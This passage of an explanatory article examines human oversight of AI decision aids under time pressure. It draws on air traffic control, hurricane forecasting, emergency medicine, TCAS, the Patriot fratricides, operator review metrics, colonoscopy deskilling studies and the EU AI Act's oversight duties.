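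In a later study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden advice generated by machine learning. Controllers could accept a proposed heading or change it slightly or substantially, and the Swedish group could also reject it. Advice that ignored controllers' habits and aimed for the best route got the highest agreement ratings in one Italian scenario and the lowest in one Swedish scenario. Controllers tended to respond better when the advice kept aircraft about as far apart as the controllers usually did. When the display explained the planned distance more fully, controllers who preferred a different distance tended to change the advice more.

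A controller who refuses advice for reasons of style loses little if their own solution is just as safe and already worked out. In that case, *C*₂ in the decision rule is close to zero. *C*₂ rises if the model's route is better, or if finding another route takes time the controller needs for other aircraft.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Operators do not seem to be good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If they were, a person working with a model should do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments, mostly with AI that did not generate text or images. On average, people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. They still outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

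Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers on people working with generative AI and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. So letting an operator freely overrule a more accurate model will often lower accuracy. The operator should have a specific reason to refuse a recommendation, such as a missing input or a side effect, not just a different opinion.

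These findings are limited, partly because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis allow a comparison with AI alone. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also makes the comparison slightly unfair, because luck may have helped the winner. Averages over ordinary tasks are also weak evidence about rare, catastrophic errors, where an operator's refusal matters most.

Combining a person's separate answer with the model's may work better than asking the person to judge the model's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

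Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. The German screening study gives an idea of what such a division could achieve. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the women screened with and without it.

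The AI also labelled 59% of the scans in its group as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of those cases for discussion with colleagues, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Overruling the label was therefore worthwhile only if missing one cancer is worse than about 94 needless recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, the AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's instead of 17.6%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5%. But that round of screening would have missed the 20 cancers.

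### A surprising forecast that proved right

In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model alone predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast at nearly every time range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The centre's forecasters could see the model's output, but they had reason to be cautious. Franklin, a former forecaster there, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box" to people used to seeing how physics-based models handle wind, pressure and sea temperature.

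Five days ahead, the model gave Hurricane Melissa an 80% chance of hitting Jamaica at Category 5. The centre partly followed the model, forecasting rapid strengthening that day but only to Category 4, according to slides from NOAA, its parent agency. The track it predicted a day later over western Jamaica was only 11 nautical miles (20 km) off. Google DeepMind reports that the centre correctly raised its forecast to Category 5 while the storm still had Category 1 winds.

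Preparing made sense even without full trust in the model. If failing to prepare for such a storm is 20 times as bad as preparing needlessly, preparation is worthwhile when the storm's probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. Jamaica should therefore have prepared even if forecasters had thought the probability was 10% rather than the model's 80%. Forecasting Category 4 at first also did little harm, because a storm of that strength already called for major preparations and the centre could revise its forecast six hours later.

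## Keeping people in charge when there are only seconds or minutes

Hurricane forecasters could revise their Melissa forecast six hours later, but a grid dispatcher or an air traffic controller may have only 90 seconds. Suppose a model makes 40 recommendations an hour and an operator needs two minutes to check each one. Even an operator who does nothing else can properly check only 30 an hour. If the operator must approve every action, they will approve at least ten an hour without a proper check.

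Halving the number to 20 an hour reduces checking to 40 minutes of each hour, but recommendations can still queue. If they arrive at random, there is a 49% chance that another will appear during any two-minute check, and each waits two minutes on average before the operator gets to it. At 27 an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is nine minutes. Waits are longer in emergencies because recommendations arrive in bursts.

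An organisation can also work out how much checking fits into a single deadline. Suppose a power line will disconnect in 90 seconds unless the dispatcher acts. The dispatcher might need 15 seconds to notice and read the recommendation, 10 to decide and 25 to carry it out, which leaves 40 for checking. That is enough to read a second instrument but not to run a simulation that takes several minutes. If another alarm takes up 30 of those 40 seconds, the dispatcher has 10 left for checking.

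### Whether haste makes people accept wrong advice

Time pressure can make people accept more wrong advice, especially if they see it before forming their own view. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked 316 members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Only some participants worked with countdown timers.

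When the AI's suggestion came first, participants matched its wrong or inferior answers 41% of the time without timers and 59% of the time with them. Their accuracy score fell only from 77% to 74% with timers, while the score of people working without AI fell from 66% to 51%. The AI therefore helped hurried people overall, even though they accepted more of its bad advice. That tradeoff is acceptable only if the AI's mistakes are no worse than the ones people would have made without it.

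Other participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion. They agreed with bad advice 36% of the time without timers and 44% with them. They took 55 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, and participants who saw the suggestion first, without this safeguard, took 41.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed sessions, and the timers did not clearly increase their reliance on bad advice. But people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was gone, so operators may also keep hurrying after an emergency has passed.

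Experts showed a different pattern in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate for the same images. Half the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

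After wrong AI advice, experts replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The countdown seemed to make these errors larger, with final estimates off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference may be due to chance. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI.

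*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that, across all the images, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, though still slightly less than their own earlier estimates. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same research group, reports that experts usually gave more weight to advice close to their own view, and that this tendency weakened under time pressure. A hurried expert may therefore be less put off by an output that looks strange.

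Research on trauma care shows how advice can arrive too late to matter. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers on 12 simulated emergencies. Each case began with a spoken report of about a minute and a half. Participants had to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery no later than 30 seconds after the report ended. They had no AI help in three cases, an AI summary of the patient's information in three, and a summary followed by recommendations in six. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

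The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone made no clear difference. But in a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, participants had moved on before it appeared. The final answers they chose before seeing a recommendation were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% without AI, so the recommendations probably don't explain the whole improvement.

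Participants stayed to see 71 of the wrong recommendations and switched to a wrong answer after only two of them. They kept a wrong answer 51 times after seeing a correct recommendation. The experiment had no untimed group, so it can't show how much of this reluctance to change answers came from time pressure.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that help explain these results. When the AI's advice came first, people with more time were better at moving away from wrong advice. When people answered first, those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's advice. Time pressure seems to make people stick with whichever answer came first. Rushed operators will therefore let more of the model's errors through if they see its advice first, and miss more of its corrections if they answer first.

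*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey's study of luggage screening, supports letting people make their own assessment before they see the aid's advice. Time pressure made decisions worse, and the aid reduced that harm only when its advice came second. Even then, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Evidence from military tasks is more limited. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning simulated missile strikes used automation more often under time pressure, with no significant change in strategy. The West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, but the main task had no untimed version for comparison. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they had read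 that it was still being tested. This information made little difference to a comparison group from the general public. A few words about testing may therefore help a trained operator even when there is no time for an explanation.

### AI guidance in a chemical control room

Participants in these experiments mostly had to give one answer at a time. A control room operator also has to understand what the plant is doing, because the next problem may begin before the current one is over.

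*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 48 participants were mostly students, many of them in chemical engineering. All had written procedures on screen, and 25 also had an AI system that identified faults and recommended actions. The participants faced a failure of the tank's pressure control, a failure of its nitrogen supply and a cooling fault that could overheat the reactor.

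| Fault | Time to first action without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Reactor cooling | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (not a significant difference) |

When the researchers asked questions about the plant during the scenarios, the AI group did worse. In questionnaires afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness similarly, so the AI group may not have noticed that it understood less. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through the ordinary procedures take longer but learn more about the situation.

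The evidence that the AI reduced workload is weak. The AI group reported less frustration, but its overall workload score was not significantly lower. Its average heart rate was lower, but the difference was borderline significant in one statistical test and not significant in another.

It is also unclear whether faster action led to better results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues rated performance by recovery time and found that the AI group did better on the two tank faults. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment and found that both groups recovered the plant about equally well. Its combined measure of performance favoured the group without AI. The AI system was least helpful during the cooling fault, which set off a flood of alarms. Operators would most need help in that situation, but those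 with AI had trouble recovering the plant and following the recommended settings precisely.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use AI guidance when they don't have time to complete the normal procedures, and use the procedures when they do. Using the procedures would also give operators practice in running the plant without the AI, in case it fails.

### Matching the arrangement to the time available

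The less time there is, the more of the decision people have to make beforehand. An organisation can choose among four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time needed during the event | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Enough to check and approve it | A good action comes too late, or approval becomes a formality |
| The system acts unless a person stops it | Enough to notice an error and stop it | A bad action goes ahead unnoticed |
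| The system acts automatically within fixed limits | None | The limits don't suit the situation |
| A person must obey the machine | Enough to carry out the instruction | Nobody corrects a wrong instruction |

Whether a system should wait for approval or act unless stopped depends on what should happen when the operator is too busy to respond. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the operator can't review 40% of its recommendations before the deadline. If each action needs approval, 38% of all recommendations are right but never carried out. If the system acts unless stopped, 2% of all recommendations are wrong and carried out unchecked. For the recommendations the operator can't review, requiring approval is better only if a wrong action is more than 19 times as bad as failing to take a right one.

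When people don't have time to stop an action, they can still set limits on it in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this role "over the loop": a person sets the objectives and reviews overall performance instead of individual decisions. In power grids, for example, relays disconnect a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, using settings that engineers chose beforehand.

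A learning system needs limits that don't depend on its own output. In the formaldehyde plant, a model built from physical equations proposed a safe range for a setting, and a learned model then suggested an exact value. If the value fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

Limits on single actions may not be enough. A model allowed to change a generator's output by at most 20 megawatts at a time could still change it by 200 megawatts in ten steps. The organisation therefore also needs to limit the total change and require a person's approval to exceed that limit.

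### When pilots must obey the machine

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which uses fixed rules instead of machine learning. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. If two aircraft with TCAS are in danger of colliding, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The instructions usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should start to respond within about five seconds.

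On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

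Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller's display didn't show the TCAS instructions, so he couldn't know that they conflicted with his own. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

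Obeying TCAS matters because the two crews' actions have to be compatible. If each crew independently ignored 10% of instructions, at least one crew would disobey in 19% of encounters. A crew has little time to find better information than TCAS has, and following an unnecessary instruction usually means only a small change in altitude. These conditions don't hold for many other machines, including some that give their operators just as little time.

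In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The system had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked a communications link that could have given it a wider view of the airspace. If the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

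On April 2, 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Operating that way might be necessary during a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles.

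Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Testers would need about 60,000 error-free flights to rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence. A Patriot crew therefore can't rely on a good test record as much as a pilot can rely on TCAS, especially since a false alarm can kill people.

Holding fire is also dangerous, because a real missile could kill the crew or the people they are defending. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved the Navy pilot, because the system had classified the jet as one. A better limit would use information from outside the system. For example, the battery could be required to hold fire in a flight corridor until another radar or headquarters confirms the target.

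### How operators gain time

Most settings allow more time than a TCAS instruction does, and organisations can often create more. One way is to give operators an early low-confidence warning, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe for grid operators. A warning ten minutes ahead would leave time for a simulation that a 90-second deadline rules out. Operators also need alarms from instruments that don't depend on the model.

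Air traffic managers can reduce the number of decisions each controller faces by opening unused neighbouring sectors or redrawing sector boundaries. In the opening arithmetic, if two people share the 27 recommendations an hour equally, the average wait before a check falls from nine minutes to about 50 seconds. This works only if the second person can check recommendations without repeatedly consulting the first.

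Controllers also often work a sector in pairs, with one speaking to pilots while the other plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. The night shift at Zurich was working without that second controller. Gaube and colleagues recommend a further division, with frontline staff handling individual outputs, developers watching for gradual changes in the model, and compliance staff enforcing the rules. A controller with seconds to separate two aircraft should not also have to work out whether the model has become less accurate since last month.

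Ranking alarms reduces what people have to read. The US transmission grid has about 140 primary and backup control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The much smaller formaldehyde simulator had 80 alarms with different priorities, plus irrelevant ones. Reading 80 alarms at five seconds each would take almost seven minutes. Ranking can save most of that time, but a model may put the important alarm at the bottom. Engineers should therefore fix the priority of the most dangerous alarms in advance.

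With less than a minute to act, an operator may do better with one recommendation and a safe alternative than with several options. A tool like GridOptions, which offers several actions, is most useful when engineers have time to compare them. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, seeing several options didn't improve physicians' choices even without a tight deadline.

In emergency medicine, an AI system has to provide information before people make up their minds. In about half the decisions in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, participants gave an initial answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings. Some used the AI summary to spot abnormal results and check their reasoning, so a hospital could show the summary from the start and add a recommendation as soon as the evidence supports one. Participants also worried about the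 legal consequences of ignoring a recommendation. Doctors with that worry may follow advice they distrust, so a hospital needs to settle in advance who is responsible.

A holding action keeps the situation safe while people find out what is wrong. In the formaldehyde plant, pressure in the tank kept falling during the two minutes the backup nitrogen supply took to start. The AI recommended reducing the pump's power, which slowed the fall. A good holding action is quick, easy to reverse and safe even if the model has misdiagnosed the fault. The plant's system, for example, initially identified a control valve as the cause of the nitrogen failure and corrected the diagnosis after ten seconds. Some situations don't allow such a pause, as when a patient is bleeding heavily and can't wait for a second diagnosis.

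An operator also needs to know how long the fallback takes to start. If switching to manual control takes three minutes and the plant becomes dangerous in five, the operator has two minutes to decide. Operators can time the switch in rehearsals and check whether the fallback works when other equipment has failed. At Überlingen, maintenance had disabled Zurich's main telephone system and part of its conflict warning system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call, but couldn't get through.

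### Whether a hurried person provides any safety

Gaube and colleagues argue that people may sometimes be unable to oversee AI effectively, and that poor oversight can create an illusion of control. On this view, a rushed approval may be worse than none, because managers may count it as a safeguard and neglect better ones. Designers who accept the argument would replace the approval step with fixed limits, slow the process down, or keep AI out of the task.

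Others think a hurried person can still catch some errors. In the alien-medicine experiment, the half of participants who relied least on bad advice scored higher than either the AI alone or people without AI, even with timers. The comparison is biased in their favor, because the team had sorted participants by how often they followed bad advice. But reliance in the first half of the session predicted reliance in the second, so some people seem to be consistently better at resisting wrong advice.

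Designers who take this side would keep a person in charge and improve the conditions in which that person decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the system, practise on cases where it is wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding should not harm their careers, even if the organisation measures them by how many cases they process. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the display to the person. Someone who relies too much on AI could answer hard questions before seeing its advice, while others could see the advice immediately to save time.

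Which side is right depends on how many errors people catch and how many good actions they block. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are wrong, and its supervisor mistakenly blocks 5% of the right ones, or about 50. If the supervisor has time to catch eight of the wrong actions, the veto is worthwhile if a wrong action is more than about six times as bad as blocking a right one. If the supervisor is rushed and catches only two, a wrong action has to be more than about 25 times as bad. A rushed veto could still be worthwhile before a missile launch, but probably not before a small change in a generator's output.

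The supervisor may also be able to stop the whole system after several strange actions, even without time to judge any one of them. That requires an off switch that leaves the equipment in a safe state and a fallback ready to take over. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to re-examine the report, so their success is weak evidence of what a person can catch in ten seconds. If there is no time for a useful check, an organisation should not count approval as protection against a single wrong action. It should concentrate on the limits, and give the supervisor authority to tighten them or switch the system off.

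## Measuring and improving human oversight after each event

An organisation has to review decisions afterwards to learn which ones its operators got right. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But serious harm is rare, so a hospital or grid company might wait years to see a difference. In the meantime, it can measure the share of wrong outputs that operators catch, the share of right ones they refuse, and how quickly they step in.

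Overrides are easier to count, but the count means little by itself. Suppose operators in two control rooms each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones refused | 18 | 11 |
| Right ones refused | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong ones carried out | 2 | 89 |

Room A and Room B both have an override rate of 2%, but Room A has a good model and attentive operators, while Room B has a poor model and operators who miss 89% of the errors. A manager who knew only the override rate couldn't tell the rooms apart. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking.

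### A review of 200 decisions

To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which outputs were right. Suppose a hospital picks 200 of a model's recommendations at random, and senior doctors judge each one using later test results.

| | Operator followed it | Operator refused it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 179 | 21 | 200 |

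The operators caught 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations (60%) and refused 9 of the 180 correct ones (5%). The hospital needs both figures, since an operator who refused every recommendation would catch every error.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, like deciding whether a faint mark on a radar screen is an aircraft. The standard measure of how well a person tells the two cases apart is

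*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong outputs caught) − *z*(share of right outputs refused),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here *d*′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. If the operators became more suspicious without getting any better at spotting errors, *d*′ would stay the same. They could then catch 80% of the errors only by refusing about 15% of the right recommendations, or 26 instead of 9. Better training or better information should raise *d*′ itself.

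The hospital can also estimate the harm avoided. If, as before, following a wrong recommendation causes a loss of *C*₁ and refusing a right one causes a loss of *C*₂, the operators' refusals prevented a net loss of 12*C*₁ − 9*C*₂. With *C*₁ = 10 and *C*₂ = 2, that is 102, while the eight errors they missed caused a loss of 80. If the losses vary a lot between patients, reviewers should estimate them case by case, because one missed error can outweigh all the others.

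A refusal also has to come in time. For each error, reviewers should note when the first sign appeared, when the operator stepped in, and when it became too late to prevent harm, because an average response time could obscure late refusals. If three of the 12 refusals came too late, the operators prevented only 45% of the errors from doing harm.

The 60% is a rough estimate because the sample contains only 20 wrong recommendations. The 95% confidence interval for the operators' true catch rate is about 36% to 81%.

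### Reviewing the outputs that operators accepted

If the senior doctors had reviewed only the 21 refusals, they would have found none of the eight missed errors. But most accepted outputs are right, so reviewing all of them would waste time. A hospital could review every refusal and a random tenth of the acceptances, as long as it counts each error found in that tenth as ten errors.

Suppose a hospital's operators refuse 210 of a month's 2,000 recommendations, and 120 of those refusals are correct. Reviewers check a tenth of the 1,790 accepted recommendations (179) and find eight errors, so the operators probably missed about 80 in all. They therefore caught about 120 of 200 errors, or 60%. If the hospital counted only the eight missed errors that reviewers found, it would divide 120 by 128 and believe that its operators catch 94% of errors.

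Reviewers can make the same mistakes as operators, so they should judge each case before they learn what the model recommended and what the operator did. If two reviewers judge some cases separately, the hospital can see how often they disagree. Reviewers should also be able to answer "can't tell", because some decisions, such as the exact dose of a drug for sepsis, have no known best answer.

### What to record

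A review depends on what the organisation saved at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, asks whether an organisation could reconstruct a clinician's override six months later. It would need to know what the clinician saw, the confidence score on the screen, the model version, the other information available, and whether the clinician could intervene.

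Software can save most of this automatically, and should do so for accepted outputs too. The operator only has to add a reason and what they did instead, preferably before the outcome is known. For example, a radiologist might write: "AI flagged a bleed at the edge of the skull. Looks like an image fault. Scanner 3. Read the scan unaided." That takes a few seconds, and naming the scanner could later help someone find a pattern.

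The record should also state how long the operator had to check the output. If a lack of time comes up often in the notes, the organisation should change the staffing or the alarms before it blames the operators.

### Planting errors in drills

Reviewing ordinary work is a slow way to measure how operators respond to a good model's errors, because the errors are rare. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a random sample of 200 outputs will contain about two errors. A drill can present 20 errors in an afternoon by planting them, as in the intensive care and mammography experiments.

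Drills are safest in a simulator or on old cases. A planted error in live work could reach a patient or a power line if the safeguard failed, and it could distract the operator from a real problem.

The errors in a drill should include plausible ones and missing alarms, since people handle these worse than they handle extreme recommendations. The drill should also include correct outputs that look strange. Otherwise, an operator could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual.

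People probably look harder when they expect errors, so they are likely to catch a larger share of them in a drill than in ordinary work. Spreading a few errors among many routine cases makes the result more realistic. Afterwards, each operator should see the errors they missed, because ordinary work rarely provides that feedback.

One drill provides too little data to rank individual operators. Someone who catches 14 of 20 errors may have a true catch rate anywhere between 46% and 88%. If a team of five catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%, which is precise enough to show a large change from one year to the next.

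### From one operator's note to the withdrawal of a model

Someone has to act on these records. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person watches individual outputs and stops or changes one before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many outputs and can retrain the model or reorganise the work around it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. One person can work in several layers, as when a radiologist overrides an output and also reports a pattern.

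The main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. In a hypothetical case, the radiologist's note about scanner 3 is one of 12 notes about false bleeds that month. The hospital's clinical safety officer groups the notes and finds that nine concern scanner 3, which produces only a quarter of the scans. By chance alone, nine or more of the 12 notes would concern scanner 3 about four times in 10,000.

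The officer then has colleagues check a sample of scanner 3's other images, including those where the tool raised no alert. They find two bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed. This is a much more serious problem than false alerts that take up a radiologist's time, because a missed bleed can kill a patient.

The hospital can restrict the tool immediately, before anyone knows the cause. Radiologists read scanner 3's images without it, and the tool stays in use on the other scanners while the officer checks its results there. In Gaube and colleagues' version, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

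The vendor finds a distribution shift: a software update on scanner 3 has changed how its images look. Reversing the update might be enough. Otherwise the vendor can retrain the model on images from the updated scanner. The hospital should then run the new version silently on all its scanners, because a correction for one can worsen results on another. If nobody can explain the errors, or the retrained model still misses bleeds, the hospital should withdraw the model. Meanwhile a compliance officer checks that staff are obeying the restriction and that the hospital has sent any reports the law requires.

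When a single error could be fatal, the hospital can suspend the tool after the first note instead of waiting for a dozen, and lift the suspension if the review finds nothing.

Notes can also get lost between layers. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other. Naming one person who has to answer each note by a set date would reduce that risk. They tested whether the template was practical but didn't measure whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

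### Whether people lose skill when they rely on AI

Catch rates can fall even if the model and the procedures stay the same, because operators may lose the skills they need to judge the model's outputs or work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

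Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. From then on, examinations were done with or without AI depending on the date. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

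The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The doctors may have become less attentive when they had no AI to prompt them.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubts that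 doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose real skill within three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

The study's other results are also reasons for caution. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the 28.4% from before its introduction, although that difference was not significant. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain a low rate with the AI on more easily than lost skill could. The drop in detection without the AI was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them examined by the five women. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did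 not change.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
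|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the result is precise enough to make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely. The inexperienced group may have improved through two years of practice, which could have hidden some loss. Three of its seven members also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

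The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

The Polish team, replying to critics, described its work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats the Polish result as an early signal. The two studies give an organisation good reason to monitor its operators' unaided skill, but they don't establish that AI will reduce that skill.

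### What practice without the model can do

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study published under the same title, recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also advise hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors can sensibly spend less effort on a task that a tool does reliably, provided the hospital preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads them.

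Such practice keeps people familiar with the fallback, which they may need suddenly after a cyberattack or a computer failure. It also lets the organisation measure unaided skill, although this takes many cases. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 each, so a hospital would have to combine results from many doctors or use simulated cases with known answers.

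Switching off the AI regularly may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, the doctors' detection rate without AI was lower in the second period than before. If that decline was real, it happened even though they did 47% of their examinations in that period without AI. Practice may work better when people learn afterwards what they missed, though neither colonoscopy study tested this.

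People also can't learn to recognise the model's mistakes by practising without it. If the model improves patients' results, practising without it in live care makes those results worse, so simulation is better where a realistic simulator exists.

### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these practices for high-risk systems. *Article 14* requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state.

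The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. In the CT example, the missed bleeds could have triggered that duty.

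These obligations do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety rules. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

### The US position on urgent medical decisions

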